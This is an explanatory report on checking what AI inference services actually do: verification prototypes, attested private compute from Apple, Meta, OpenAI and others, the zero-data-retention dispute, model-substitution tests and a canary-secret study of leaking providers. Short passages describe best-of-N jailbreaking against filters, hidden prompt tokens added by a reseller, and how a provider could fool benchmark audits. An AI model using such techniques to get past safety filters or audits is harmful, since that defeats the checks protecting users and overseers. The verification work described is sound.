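A rerun often gives a different answer even when everybody is honest. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, then adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which it rounds to 101.

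*LLM-42* (2026) explains that GPUs run calculations in whichever order is fastest for the number of requests they are processing together. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers depending on how busy the service is. When two tokens are almost equally likely, these differences can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer then follows from that token. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't prevent this. *Vosti* (2026) adds that caching and scheduling can also change the inputs to the GPU's calculations, so fixing the arithmetic alone isn't enough to make outputs repeatable.

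Some engineers have tried to make the results repeat exactly. LLM-42 generates tokens in the usual way, then replays them in fixed-size batches so that the additions always happen in the same order. It releases the tokens only after this check. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results on three types of GPU for the layers that do most of the multiplication. If results repeat exactly, a dispute is easy to settle by checking whether the two answers match. *EigenAI* (2026) bases its whole verification scheme on exact repetition.

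Other prototypes accept small differences and measure whether they are larger than rounding would explain. *DiFR* (2025) has the provider and the checker use the same random seed, the starting value for the random numbers that pick each token, which leaves an honest provider very little freedom in what it sends. The method distinguished the genuine model from one with weights rounded to 4 bits using 300 tokens of output, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the provider also sent compressed fingerprints of the model's activations, two tokens were enough.

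The two sides have to match in small details for this to work. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives the example of Ollama, a program for running models. If only one candidate token is left, Ollama may pick it without drawing a random number. If the checker's software draws one anyway, its later random numbers will no longer match Ollama's.

Rerunning requests could have been quite effective against Claude Fable's original safeguard. A checker would still have had to sample thousands of requests at random to find an affected one, but wouldn't have had to judge whether the answer was suspiciously weak, because running the declared model on the same prompt should have produced visibly different numbers. This assumes that the provider kept the requests, which conflicts with zero data retention, and that the declared configuration didn't already include the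 safeguard.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya extends the idea to rival governments that share no trusted chips. Devices on the data centre's network would record its traffic and give the other side only signed hashes. The other side could later pick records at random and have them rerun in an isolated room. Several devices from different supply chains would repeat each security-critical calculation, so that neither side had to trust the other's hardware. The plan relies heavily on guards, cameras and inspections, and is still a draft for criticism.

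### Anthropic's prototype

Anthropic promised in 2026 to build a prototype of "provable inference". *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI's account of a meeting on AI verification, quotes the company describing it as a way of "signing" outputs so that others can attribute them to a specific set of weights. In May, Anthropic listed provable inference among its "moonshot" security projects, which had target dates in September.

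On October 19, Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype that runs on its production service and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. While developing it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which exposed one rare and harmless fault. It also renamed the project "inference verification", dropping the word "provable" because it now thinks several approaches can give high assurance and that the word suggests too narrow a one.

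This is progress, since most of the systems above have run only in laboratories. So far it benefits Anthropic, which can use the checks to detect tampering by an intruder or an employee. The update doesn't explain the method, give its cost or offer customers and auditors a way to run the check themselves. Song objects that a signed receipt is a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. FlashProve would answer that objection, but its published results are for Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights anyone can download, not for Claude.

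### Trust, cost and scale compared

The costs below come from different hardware and tasks, so only large differences between them mean much.

| Approach | What users must trust | Reported cost | Largest model reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits | Amazon's TEE and the audit's design | About 48 times GPU inference | 8 billion parameters, rounded to 4 bits |
| Proof-of-Guardrail | Amazon's TEE, the filter and any outside services it calls | 25% to 38% slower; server 18.5 times the price | No fixed limit, since the model runs outside the TEE |
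| AFTUNE | Intel's TEE and enough random checks | Inference 4% to 15% slower, plus the checks | 14 billion |
| Grant-evaluation design | The TEE and whoever keeps the list of approved hashes | Not measured | Not built |
| FlashProve | The cryptography and the published commitment | 71 to 93 times the time to read a prompt | 400 billion, with 16 billion active |
| FlashProve-Next | The cryptography, the rounding limits and enough random checks | 450 seconds for one response | 0.6 billion in the main test |
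| Rerunning requests | Whoever holds the weights and the records | One extra run for each request checked | Any model the checker can run |
| Anthropic's prototype | Anthropic | Not published | Models in its production service |

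## What deployed private AI services let outsiders check

Most of the prototypes above have never had customers, but several companies already offer services that attest to their software or prevent their own staff from reading stored conversations. How much outsiders can learn about such a service depends largely on who is allowed to read the code that the hashes identify.

If nobody outside the company may read the code, a matching hash proves only that the server is running something the company approved. The company can show the code to auditors it chooses, show it to customers under confidentiality terms, or publish it. Phala and NEAR AI, two small providers, build on published source code. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how volunteers look for flaws in that code.

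### What Apple publishes

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that need a larger model than an iPhone, iPad or Mac can run. Apple described the design before launch, so its account is a set of commitments. Private Cloud Compute, Meta's Private Processing and Google's Private AI Compute are now in production, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*.

The servers use Apple's own chips and a stripped-down version of its phone and computer operating systems. Apple left out general-purpose logging and the remote shells that administrators normally use to log in to a running server. Its engineers receive only the types of metrics and log entries that Apple has specified in advance. Each server runs only the programs on a list that Apple has signed for it, and nobody can add to the list while the server is running.

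The server deletes a request's data once it has returned the answer. It also encrypts its data storage with random keys that it never saves and replaces at every restart, so any data that a programming mistake leaves behind becomes unreadable after the next restart.

Once a device has checked a group of servers against the public log, it encrypts the request so that only servers that pass can read it. The load balancer, which distributes requests among the servers, has no key to decrypt the request. It can read a small amount of routing information, such as which model the request is for.

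Apple promised to log the measurements of all the code and to publish the software image of every production build, including the operating system, the applications and all relevant executables. A researcher can check a published image against the log. The researcher doesn't need a reproducible build, because they examine the program that runs and don't have to connect it to source code.

Researchers have to work mostly from compiled programs, which are much harder to follow than source code. Apple said it would periodically publish source code for some of the security-critical parts. It also promised unencrypted copies of the bootloader, which starts the machine, and the firmware of the Secure Enclave, the chip's separate security processor. Apple had not provided such copies on any earlier platform.

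Researchers can also run the software themselves. Apple's Virtual Research Environment simulates one of the servers on a Mac, with the software changed only as much as needed to run there. A researcher could send it test prompts and look for traces of them afterwards. The simulation can't show whether someone has tampered with a physical server. Apple's bug bounty covers the whole software stack, and Apple promised especially large payments for flaws that undermine its privacy claims.

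A device only requires the software to appear in the log, and Apple has up to 90 days after logging a build to publish the image. If Apple logged a build on March 1, devices could start using it that day, while researchers might not get the image until May 30. A build that leaked data could therefore run for weeks before any outsider could find the leak. Apple couldn't cover it up afterwards by publishing a clean image, because the hash wouldn't match the log, so the arrangement deters deliberate leaks but doesn't prevent them.

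Much of the source code remains closed, and Apple's list of what it will publish doesn't mention the model's weights. The published images are therefore far better evidence of how the service handles data than of how the model behaves.

### Apple's defence against a tampered server

AMD and Intel exclude physical attacks from their threat models, but Apple includes an attacker with physical access to a server and the skill to defeat some of its hardware protections. During manufacturing, Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. Several teams examine the server again when it reaches the data centre, and an observer from outside the company monitors the process. The server gets the certificate that devices check for only after these steps.

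Apple also tries to prevent an attacker who has compromised one server from directing a particular person's requests to it. Another company runs a relay that hides the device's internet address, and a single-use credential shows that a request is legitimate without identifying the user. The load balancer therefore handles each request without information about who sent it. It gives each device a short list of servers, and the device encrypts the request so that only those servers can decrypt it.

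Suppose there were 10,000 servers, and each device encrypted its request so that only 20 of them, chosen at random, could decrypt it. An attacker who controlled one server could decrypt about one request in 500. If a user sent 1,000 requests, there would be about an 86% chance that the attacker could decrypt at least one. But the attacker couldn't target a particular user, and could identify the sender only if the request's text contained identifying details.

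This works well against an intruder or a rogue technician. It is weaker against Apple itself, which designs the chips, certifies the servers and writes the software that checks them on the user's device. By contrast, a provider that uses AMD's chips would have to defeat another company's hardware to forge a report. A user who distrusts Apple as a whole has to rely on the outside observer, the independent relay and whatever researchers find in the published images.

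### Meta's audit before launch

Meta's Private Processing runs WhatsApp features such as message summaries. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (May 2026) describes Incognito Chat, a text-only private conversation with Meta's assistant that also runs on Private Processing. At that time, Meta had announced but not yet released Side Chat, which would let people ask the assistant about a WhatsApp conversation without interrupting it.

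The security firm Trail of Bits audited the system before launch. Its findings are public, but readers cannot repeat all of the auditors' work. The audit found several vulnerabilities that broke WhatsApp's privacy model, and Meta patched all of them.

Eight of the problems were high severity, according to a summary of the Trail of Bits findings. Some arose because the software loaded data after the hardware had taken its measurement. This data included environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start, and ACPI tables, which describe a machine's devices to its operating system. An environment variable can tell a program to load extra code, so an operator could change what the server does without changing the measurement. The software also failed to check security patch levels correctly.

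The audit covered only the pre-launch system, and in September Sardar and colleagues still listed Meta's software as vulnerable to relay attacks. A single review can't rule out problems in later versions, or problems the reviewers didn't look for or recognise.

### The dispute over 30-day retention

Apple deletes requests as soon as it has answered them. Anthropic, by contrast, kept prompts and outputs from its strongest models for 30 days from June 9, 2026, on every platform that offered those models. It wanted to look for misuse across many requests. The rule affected business customers with zero data retention (ZDR), since Anthropic already kept other customers' conversations.

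Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. If a filter stopped 99% of the variations and each attempt were independent, an attacker would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one of 300 attempts past it. A system that keeps no record of requests can't detect that the same account has just failed hundreds of times.

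The rule came with protections. Anthropic staff could read a conversation only if the system had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked them to in writing. A small group of approved reviewers used software that prevented copying and recorded every access in a log they couldn't alter. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless a safety investigation or the law required keeping it longer. Eligible customers could also get audit logs and use their own encryption keys.

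Many customers, especially in regulated industries, still found retention hard to accept. Anthropic had expected the rule to be unpopular. Axios quotes the company as saying the rule would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't adopt it too.

On August 19, OpenAI said in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it would keep offering zero data retention (ZDR), and pointed out that retention rules conflicted with many organisations' security obligations. But it accepted Anthropic's technical argument. OpenAI's Aleah Houze gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access and what security tools can detect in another. Each conversation looks like ordinary research on its own, but together they could indicate an attack.

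By August, the two companies agreed that monitoring required a record of past conversations, but disagreed about who should keep it and who should be able to read it. Anthropic moved much closer to OpenAI's position on September 1, when it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and offered eligible customers ZDR on its Fable models until the new system was ready. On November 23, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

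### Monitoring records that the customer keeps

OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, automatically looks for patterns across a customer's conversations. Under zero data retention, the conversations stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. If the system finds a problem, OpenAI learns the category and severity, and can decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert and can share the conversations if it wants to appeal.

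US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and the company keeps flagged images for people to review even under zero data retention. The system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), customers can keep the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys and access rules. Automated software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or the use of stolen credentials. It sends warnings straight to the customer without requiring Anthropic's staff to review them. Customers must turn on customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review separately if they want all three.

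The system entered public beta in November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes its warnings as "Safety Cases" that contain neither prompts nor responses. For customers who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed service, Amazon or Google runs the monitoring and keeps the data in its own environment, so Anthropic doesn't handle the data during monitoring. Support for Microsoft's platform was still to come.

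Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers on the design. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes these customers as a self-selected group of large buyers, not a survey of the market. One bank said in Anthropic's announcement, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

The customer can verify its own side of this arrangement much better than Anthropic's. From its storage logs, it could see that the monitoring software read 40,000 conversations in one day, but not what the software did with them next. The customer has to trust Anthropic's statements that it keeps no copy and that the options don't change the model's behaviour.

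Zero data retention has also come to mean only that the provider keeps no data. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* points out that Anthropic still requires customers to store data that its systems can monitor. A court or an intruder could try to get that data from the customer.

OpenAI's August announcement doesn't mention code hashes, attestation or outside auditors for the monitoring software. The company promised a technical white paper with the rollout, and Miller links to one. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Anthropic's September one offers to let customers read the monitoring code under confidentiality terms. Customers with accounts on OpenAI's trust portal can read its SOC 2 report, an outside auditor's assessment of a company's security and privacy controls. But according to OpenAI, the latest report covers the year to June 30, 2026, which ended before the company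 previewed Private Safety Processing.

### Sealing the model's own server

Even when customers keep the records, the provider's servers can still read a prompt while answering it. OpenAI's Private Inference is meant to address this. On November 25, 2026, chief executive Sam Altman announced that the company had begun testing it with a small group of customers. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites OpenAI's product page, describes an alpha version with no published price. The service uses confidential computing, and controls that OpenAI calls strict and verifiable, to isolate customers' data while the model is running.

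On September 29, OpenAI introduced Private Intelligence, a package for businesses that consists of Private Inference and Private Safety Processing. The company calls the hardware "attested confidential environments" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*).

Anthropic's safeguards change where records are kept and who is allowed to read them, but customers still depend on the company to run the monitoring as it has described. 凤凰网 therefore overstates what these safeguards do when it concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both replacing promises with systems that make it impossible for the companies to see the data. That description could become true of Private Inference.

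Anthropic has published a design for sealing the server too. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes early research and says it is too soon to predict what products might follow. The design keeps most of the serving software, which changes often, outside the trusted part. A small program called a loader does the sensitive work:

1. The customer's request arrives encrypted. A server decrypts it, converts the text into tokens and encrypts it again.
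2. The main serving software passes the encrypted request to the loader without being able to read it.
3. The loader decrypts the request, sends it to the chip that runs the model, and encrypts the result before returning it.

The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which signs code only after several engineers have reviewed it. A keyserver stores the decryption keys and releases them only if attestation shows that the loader's machine is running the approved code with debugging turned off.

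In the basic design, the keyserver, rather than the customer, checks the attestation. If Anthropic controls the keyserver, it also decides which code to trust. The company says it is exploring versions in which other parties would validate the code and run independent keyservers. A bank could then have its own experts read each new loader before adding its hash to an approved list, and Anthropic's machines couldn't decrypt the bank's prompts until the bank had added it. But an urgent security fix might have to wait for every such customer to approve it.

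The text is also unencrypted on the server that handles it in step 1, and Anthropic's description doesn't cover that server's security. Not all AI chips fully support confidential computing, so Anthropic would rely on its cloud suppliers to protect the hypervisor and the building. The accompanying white paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), acknowledges that limits on a cloud company's staff can be hard for outsiders to verify, though a third party has done so for Amazon's Nitro system.

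The white paper requires that the model's owner be able to confirm which software handles its weights and audit where they go. It recommends that the data's owner be able to do the same for prompts and answers, but labels this optional. Without it, according to the white paper, customers have to trust the model's owner as well as the cloud company. A provider could therefore build the system and protect its weights from theft without giving customers any new way to check its promises.

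Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, lets customers check attestation more directly. Its *Confidential Computing Primer* describes Model Vault Encrypted, which runs the model in a confidential virtual machine. A separate service, Intel Trust Authority, examines the hardware's evidence and confirms that the machine's encryption key belongs to the attested environment. Customers can check the result before sending any data, so they don't have to rely on Cohere to judge the evidence. But if the processor is also Intel's, the same company built the hardware and vouches for it.

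### What is available now

The table is current as of the end of November 2026, except where it states another date. Apple's entry on code access is based on what the company committed to before launch.

| Service | Status | What a customer or user can check | Who outside the company may read the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Live | That the server runs software listed in a public log | Anyone, mostly as compiled programs |
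| Meta Private Processing | Live; Side Chat still to come in May | Attestation and log proofs, through the app | Trail of Bits, before launch, with public findings |
| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Documented product | Attestation, through Intel's service | No access described in the primer |
| Anthropic Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Public beta | Its own storage, keys and access logs | No access offered in the September announcement |
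| OpenAI Private Safety Processing | Early tests in August; rollout planned for September | Its own stored data and alerts | No access offered in the August announcement |
| OpenAI Private Inference | Alpha test with a few customers | Attested environments, by OpenAI's description | Terms not given in the launch coverage |
| Anthropic confidential inference | Research | Nothing yet | Outside validators under consideration |

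### Private messages and the case against TEEs

Messaging is a harder test for these systems than business software. WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption, so only the participants' devices can decrypt the messages. An AI feature that runs on a company's server requires the messages to be readable there too.

Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) argue in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* that AI features blur the line between what is private and what isn't. End-to-end encryption gives people a mathematical guarantee that the company can't read their messages. Portnoy and Klosowski are less worried about AI that runs entirely on the phone. When a task needs more computing power and goes to a server, companies present trusted execution environments (TEEs) as the solution, but Portnoy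 and Klosowski doubt that TEEs solve the problem.

The American Civil Liberties Union objects to Meta's system in particular. Its article *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix* argues that AI is a fundamental risk to the confidentiality of encrypted messaging, and that confidential computing rests on "shaky foundations", especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta itself. The article argues that anyone who wants AI in their chats should run it on their own device.

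The hardware attacks described earlier support this point, and encryption between two phones doesn't depend on the company's honesty in the same way. Portnoy and Klosowski acknowledge that end-to-end encryption can't control what happens to a message once it reaches a phone. But when a messaging company adds a server to the process, its users have to trust that server too.

The providers' main answer is that some tasks need large models, which need to read the text. Apple says this is why it couldn't use end-to-end encryption in the usual sense. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues that encryption and attestation give stronger guarantees than policy alone and can support safety checks without routine staff access. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates.

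OpenAI's copyright dispute with the *New York Times* illustrates the providers' argument. OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. A provider that could not read or keep those conversations would have had nothing comparable to hand over. *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat*, a commentary in favour of Meta's approach, adds that people who don't feel safe may avoid asking an assistant about a worrying symptom. But *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* concedes that these systems don't offer true guarantees like those of end-to-end encryption, because users still have to trust the chip makers, outside network operators and abuse monitoring.

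The two sides are partly comparing TEEs with different alternatives. Someone who asks Meta's assistant a medical question is already sending it to a server, so Incognito Chat can improve that person's privacy. But if one of two people in a WhatsApp chat asks for a summary, a message that would otherwise have been readable only on their phones goes to Meta's servers, and its privacy then depends on the TEE as well.

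## Tests that need no cooperation from the provider

Hashes, attestation and access to code all require the provider's cooperation. Without them, a customer can still send a service carefully chosen requests and watch what happens. Researchers have used this approach to check whether a service runs the model it advertises and whether anyone keeps or reads the prompts.

### Questions that identify a model

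Many companies host models whose weights anyone can download, and they could save money by running a smaller or compressed model than the one they sell. A host that charges for Llama-3.1-405B could run the much smaller 70B version, or it could quantize the 405B model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) simulated such substitutions in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* and tested the main methods of detecting them.

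The simplest method is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues put questions such as "Who developed you?" to four models and their 8-bit versions, 500 times each. The answers named the model's family and developer but nothing more specific. When the researchers asked directly about size or compression, the models answered correctly less than 5% of the time. Identity questions can therefore expose a Mistral model sold as a Llama, but not a small Llama sold as a large one. A provider can also use a system prompt to change the answers. When the researchers used one to tell models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba that they were LLaMA, made by Meta, the models generally repeated this, though one sometimes still answered that Mistral AI had trained it.

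An auditor can also train a classifier to recognise each model's writing style. In earlier work that Cai and colleagues cite, such classifiers distinguished different models about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in the same series about 80% of the time. When Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to detect compression, using 10,000 answers from each version of a model, the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than chance.

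Benchmark scores expose a smaller model much more easily than a compressed version of the same model. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, Llama-3-70B answered 78.2% of questions correctly, the 8B version 62.8%, and a compressed, 8-bit version of the 70B model 77.8%. By a standard sample-size calculation, an auditor who knows the genuine model's score and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would need about 60 questions for an 80% chance of noticing the 8B model. Noticing the compressed model would take about 120,000, and MMLU has only about 16,000. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the compressed model scored higher than the original.

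A provider can make benchmark scores hard to interpret by not disclosing its temperature setting, since a high temperature can lower a genuine model's score. Because benchmark questions are public, a dishonest provider could also recognise them and send only those requests to the genuine model.

### Comparing answers with a reference copy

An auditor who has the weights can run the model and compare its answers with the service's, but can't rely on the text being identical. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to various services and to their own copies of two models, always choosing the most likely token. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in rounding and serving software.

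A two-sample test allows for such variation by comparing many answers at once. One version uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart two collections of answers are:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are answers from the reference copy, y and y′ are answers from the service, E means the average, and k measures how similar two answers are. For k, Cai and colleagues counted the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose two reference answers agree in 10 positions on average, two of the service's answers agree in 12, and a reference answer and a service answer agree in 9. The result is 10 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 4. It should be close to zero if both sets of answers came from the same model.

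To test whether a value of 4 could be due to chance, the auditor randomly splits all the answers into two new groups and recalculates the value, repeating this 1,000 times. If at most 5% of the splits give 4 or higher, the auditor concludes that the two sources differ.

Cai and colleagues used 25 prompts and answers of up to 50 tokens. On smaller models, the test caught 8-bit compression less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%, which is the false-alarm rate. It did better on larger models, but only if the provider used the compressed model for every request. When only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed model, the detection rate fell to about 5%.

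The test can also flag an honest provider. Cai and colleagues point out that even reputable services can produce large MMD values for the same model, because their serving software differs. A positive result is a reason to ask the provider questions, but it doesn't prove a substitution.

Some services return log probabilities with each answer. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens, and they carry much more information than the text. Suppose the genuine model gives "Paris" a probability of 90% and a compressed copy gives it 85%. Both will usually write "Paris", but the log probabilities are −0.105 and −0.163. Every token provides another measurement, so an auditor can learn something from a single answer. Cai and colleagues compared the first 20 tokens of individual answers.

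Log probabilities also vary between systems running the same model. In the researchers' tests, changing the GPU or the serving software shifted them, especially for early tokens, and a busy commercial service may add more variation. The provider can also stop returning them. In March 2025, OpenAI's interface returned log probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at each step, while Anthropic's returned none.

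Cai and colleagues consider log probabilities the strongest of these methods but not accurate enough to catch a determined provider. They see more promise in TEEs. Running Llama-3-8B in one reduced their server's output by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by about 15% with a single request.

### Closed models and drift monitoring

Outsiders don't have the weights of a closed model such as Claude, so they can get reference answers for these comparisons only from someone they trust who serves the same model. A customer who buys Claude through a reseller, for example, could compare the reseller's answers with those from Anthropic's own service. But there is no independent copy to check Anthropic's service against.

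Drift monitoring checks whether a service has changed by sending it the same prompts every week, saving the answers, and using a two-sample test to compare new answers with earlier ones. It doesn't require access to the model's weights, and it can show roughly when a change happened. Researchers were tracking changes in ChatGPT this way by 2023, and Ristea and Mavroudis's study of model names also relied on repeated observations.

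Monitoring detects changes in a service, so it can't show whether the first answers came from the advertised model. If a provider has served a compressed version since launch, there is no change to detect. Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard was in place on release day, so answers collected that day would already have included any that it weakened. Repeated questions about AI development would probably have revealed when Anthropic replaced the safeguard, but Anthropic announced that change itself.

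Repeated testing also produces false alarms. A monitor that runs a weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes. Lowering the rate to 0.1% per test reduces that chance to about 5%, but makes small changes harder to detect. Even a correct alarm may result from a routine update to the serving software.

### Putting bait in prompts

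None of these tests can show how a service handles data, because its answers can be exactly the same whether or not it stores the prompts. An outsider can instead put something in a prompt that a thief would want to use, and watch whether anyone uses it. This works equally well on open and closed models.

Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, describes the largest such test in the sources here considered.

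Moore is chief research officer at Dragos, an industrial security company. From July to November 2026, Moore's team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. The bait planted in the prompts included web links, passwords, server names and keys to empty accounts on AWS, Amazon's cloud (Cornelißen, 2026, in *Dragos*). Nobody could plausibly have guessed the keys, so if one was used, a person or program must have read the prompt containing it.

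Many of these prompts passed through several companies. A router such as OpenRouter accepts requests through a single interface and forwards them to hosts, the companies that run the models. Requests may also pass through other routers or resellers in between, and each can read the whole prompt and answer.

*Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) explains that the researchers could trace a leak because they put each secret in exactly one request. If somebody tries to log in with a key sent on October 27 through router R to host A, the researchers' records identify the request, but either R or A could have leaked the key. If keys sent to A through other routers are also used, but keys sent through R to other hosts aren't, the leak is probably at A. Dragos saw this kind of pattern when automated programs visited some of its links two or three days after the request, regardless of which router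 had carried the prompt.

Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred ran through a system nobody could identify. One router was forwarding requests to a marketplace it hadn't disclosed. McDaniel also reports that one seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt, so a middleman may be able to change a model's answers as well as read them.

### Thefts, resellers and opened links

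At least three hosts showed signs of a breach, the earliest dating from mid-July, and none knew until Dragos told them. In the largest case, attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). They got about 200 AWS keys, tried some within hours and used them to search for more credentials. The hosts were handling real customers' requests at the same time, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

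At the other two hosts, some of the stolen requests were marked for zero data retention (ZDR). This doesn't prove that the hosts broke their promise, because an intruder can copy a prompt while the host is processing it.

Some leaks involved no intruder. On one marketplace, which gives each request to the cheapest seller, a seller could turn on logging and keep customers' prompts. The sellers Dragos traced seemed to be individuals on home internet connections. They tried the stolen logins one at a time.

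The clearest evidence against a ZDR promise came from links in prompts. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that systems at a Chinese AI lab opened the links in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models, and in about two-thirds of the requests marked ZDR or "no data collection". Reuters reported that Dragos had identified the lab as MiniMax, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026). The visits came 40 to 130 hours after the requests, according to 송 (2026) in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*. To open a link days after a request, somebody has to have kept it.

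MiniMax said on November 24 that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. It acknowledged that some of these requests were marked for zero data retention (ZDR). It said it had deleted the links and switched off the mechanism on the forwarding routes it had confirmed. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

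By MiniMax's own account, it stored part of some prompts that customers had asked it not to keep. Even a link can be sensitive, because some private documents can be opened by anyone who has the address. MiniMax's explanation could account for the visits, which Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026) attributes to unidentified parties, but outsiders can't confirm that it accounts for all of them. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told customers using three of those models to treat any secret they had sent as exposed.

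MiniMax wasn't the only company whose systems returned to links. Dragos also recorded large US providers doing so after a request.

### OpenRouter's response

On November 22 OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints. An endpoint is one provider's connection for a particular model, so one company can have many. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) states that some of the 125 lost their status only as a precaution, so the number is not a count of proven violations. By December 1 OpenRouter had not named the three providers.

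OpenRouter said the research had found no breach of its own systems and that it had notified all potentially affected customers. It is adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continuously, and is checking network routes for undisclosed forwarding. Endpoints must pass validation before they regain ZDR status. OpenRouter also lists public notices from Phala, which uses attestation; from Novita, about requests to MiniMax's models; and from Together, about prompts that leaked in June and July.

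Customers who use OpenRouter's API can restrict requests to zero-data-retention (ZDR) endpoints. They can also exclude providers that may store data, which are allowed by default. Opting out of training excludes providers that train on prompts but still allows those that only store them. All these settings depend on the accuracy of OpenRouter's information about each provider, which the study called into question.

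### Notion's disclosure

Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, published a notice about another leak before the Dragos study appeared. Notion had used the AI host Fireworks to run some models and to classify customers' chats for a feature called Insights. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Fireworks suffered two breaches that month. In the second, attackers got in through another company's cloud service, where Fireworks kept its development machines.

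According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks told Notion on November 2 that attackers had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to contain only Notion's artificial test data. Notion disconnected its systems the next morning and deleted its data from Fireworks the day after. On November 6, Fireworks said that the attackers might also have reached customer data. The final set included chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Most transcripts had no label identifying the writer or workspace, though a chat's contents can still reveal who wrote it.

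*Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that Fireworks applies zero data retention (ZDR) to its inference service by default, and that the company said it had no evidence of prompts or answers leaking from that service. Fireworks did say that parts of some customers' datasets were stolen. The two companies' statements can both be true if the transcripts were in a dataset rather than live traffic. In that case, a customer who checked only that the inference service had ZDR would have missed the second copy in the dataset.

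### Why silence doesn't prove deletion

A planted secret raises an alarm only if somebody uses it. A provider could store all prompts for years or train a model on them without anyone trying the keys they contain. An employee could read a conversation without opening its links. A careful thief might recognise that the keys are bait or save them for later.

Suppose an attacker steals 200 planted keys but tries only one stolen key in 1,000. The chance that the researchers see any attempt is 1 − 0.999<sup>200</sup>, or about 18%. Planting more keys improves the odds of catching this attacker, but doesn't help against someone who reads the keys and never uses them. If two million planted secrets produced no alarm, the researchers could be 95% confident that people use fewer than about 1.5 in a million, but they still wouldn't know how many prompts the provider had stored.

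The method may also become less effective as it becomes better known. A provider that wanted to secretly store prompts could first strip out anything resembling a key or link. Thieves who want working credentials can't avoid planted keys so easily, because they usually have to try a key to find out whether it is real. Dragos therefore recommends that developers plant such secrets in their own prompts and treat any use of one as a breach.

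## Failures found in services that use attestation

Attestation lets customers check part of a privacy promise before they send a prompt, instead of planting secrets and waiting to see whether anyone steals them. But services that use attestation have failed, often while the hardware was working correctly.

### What six systems left unchecked

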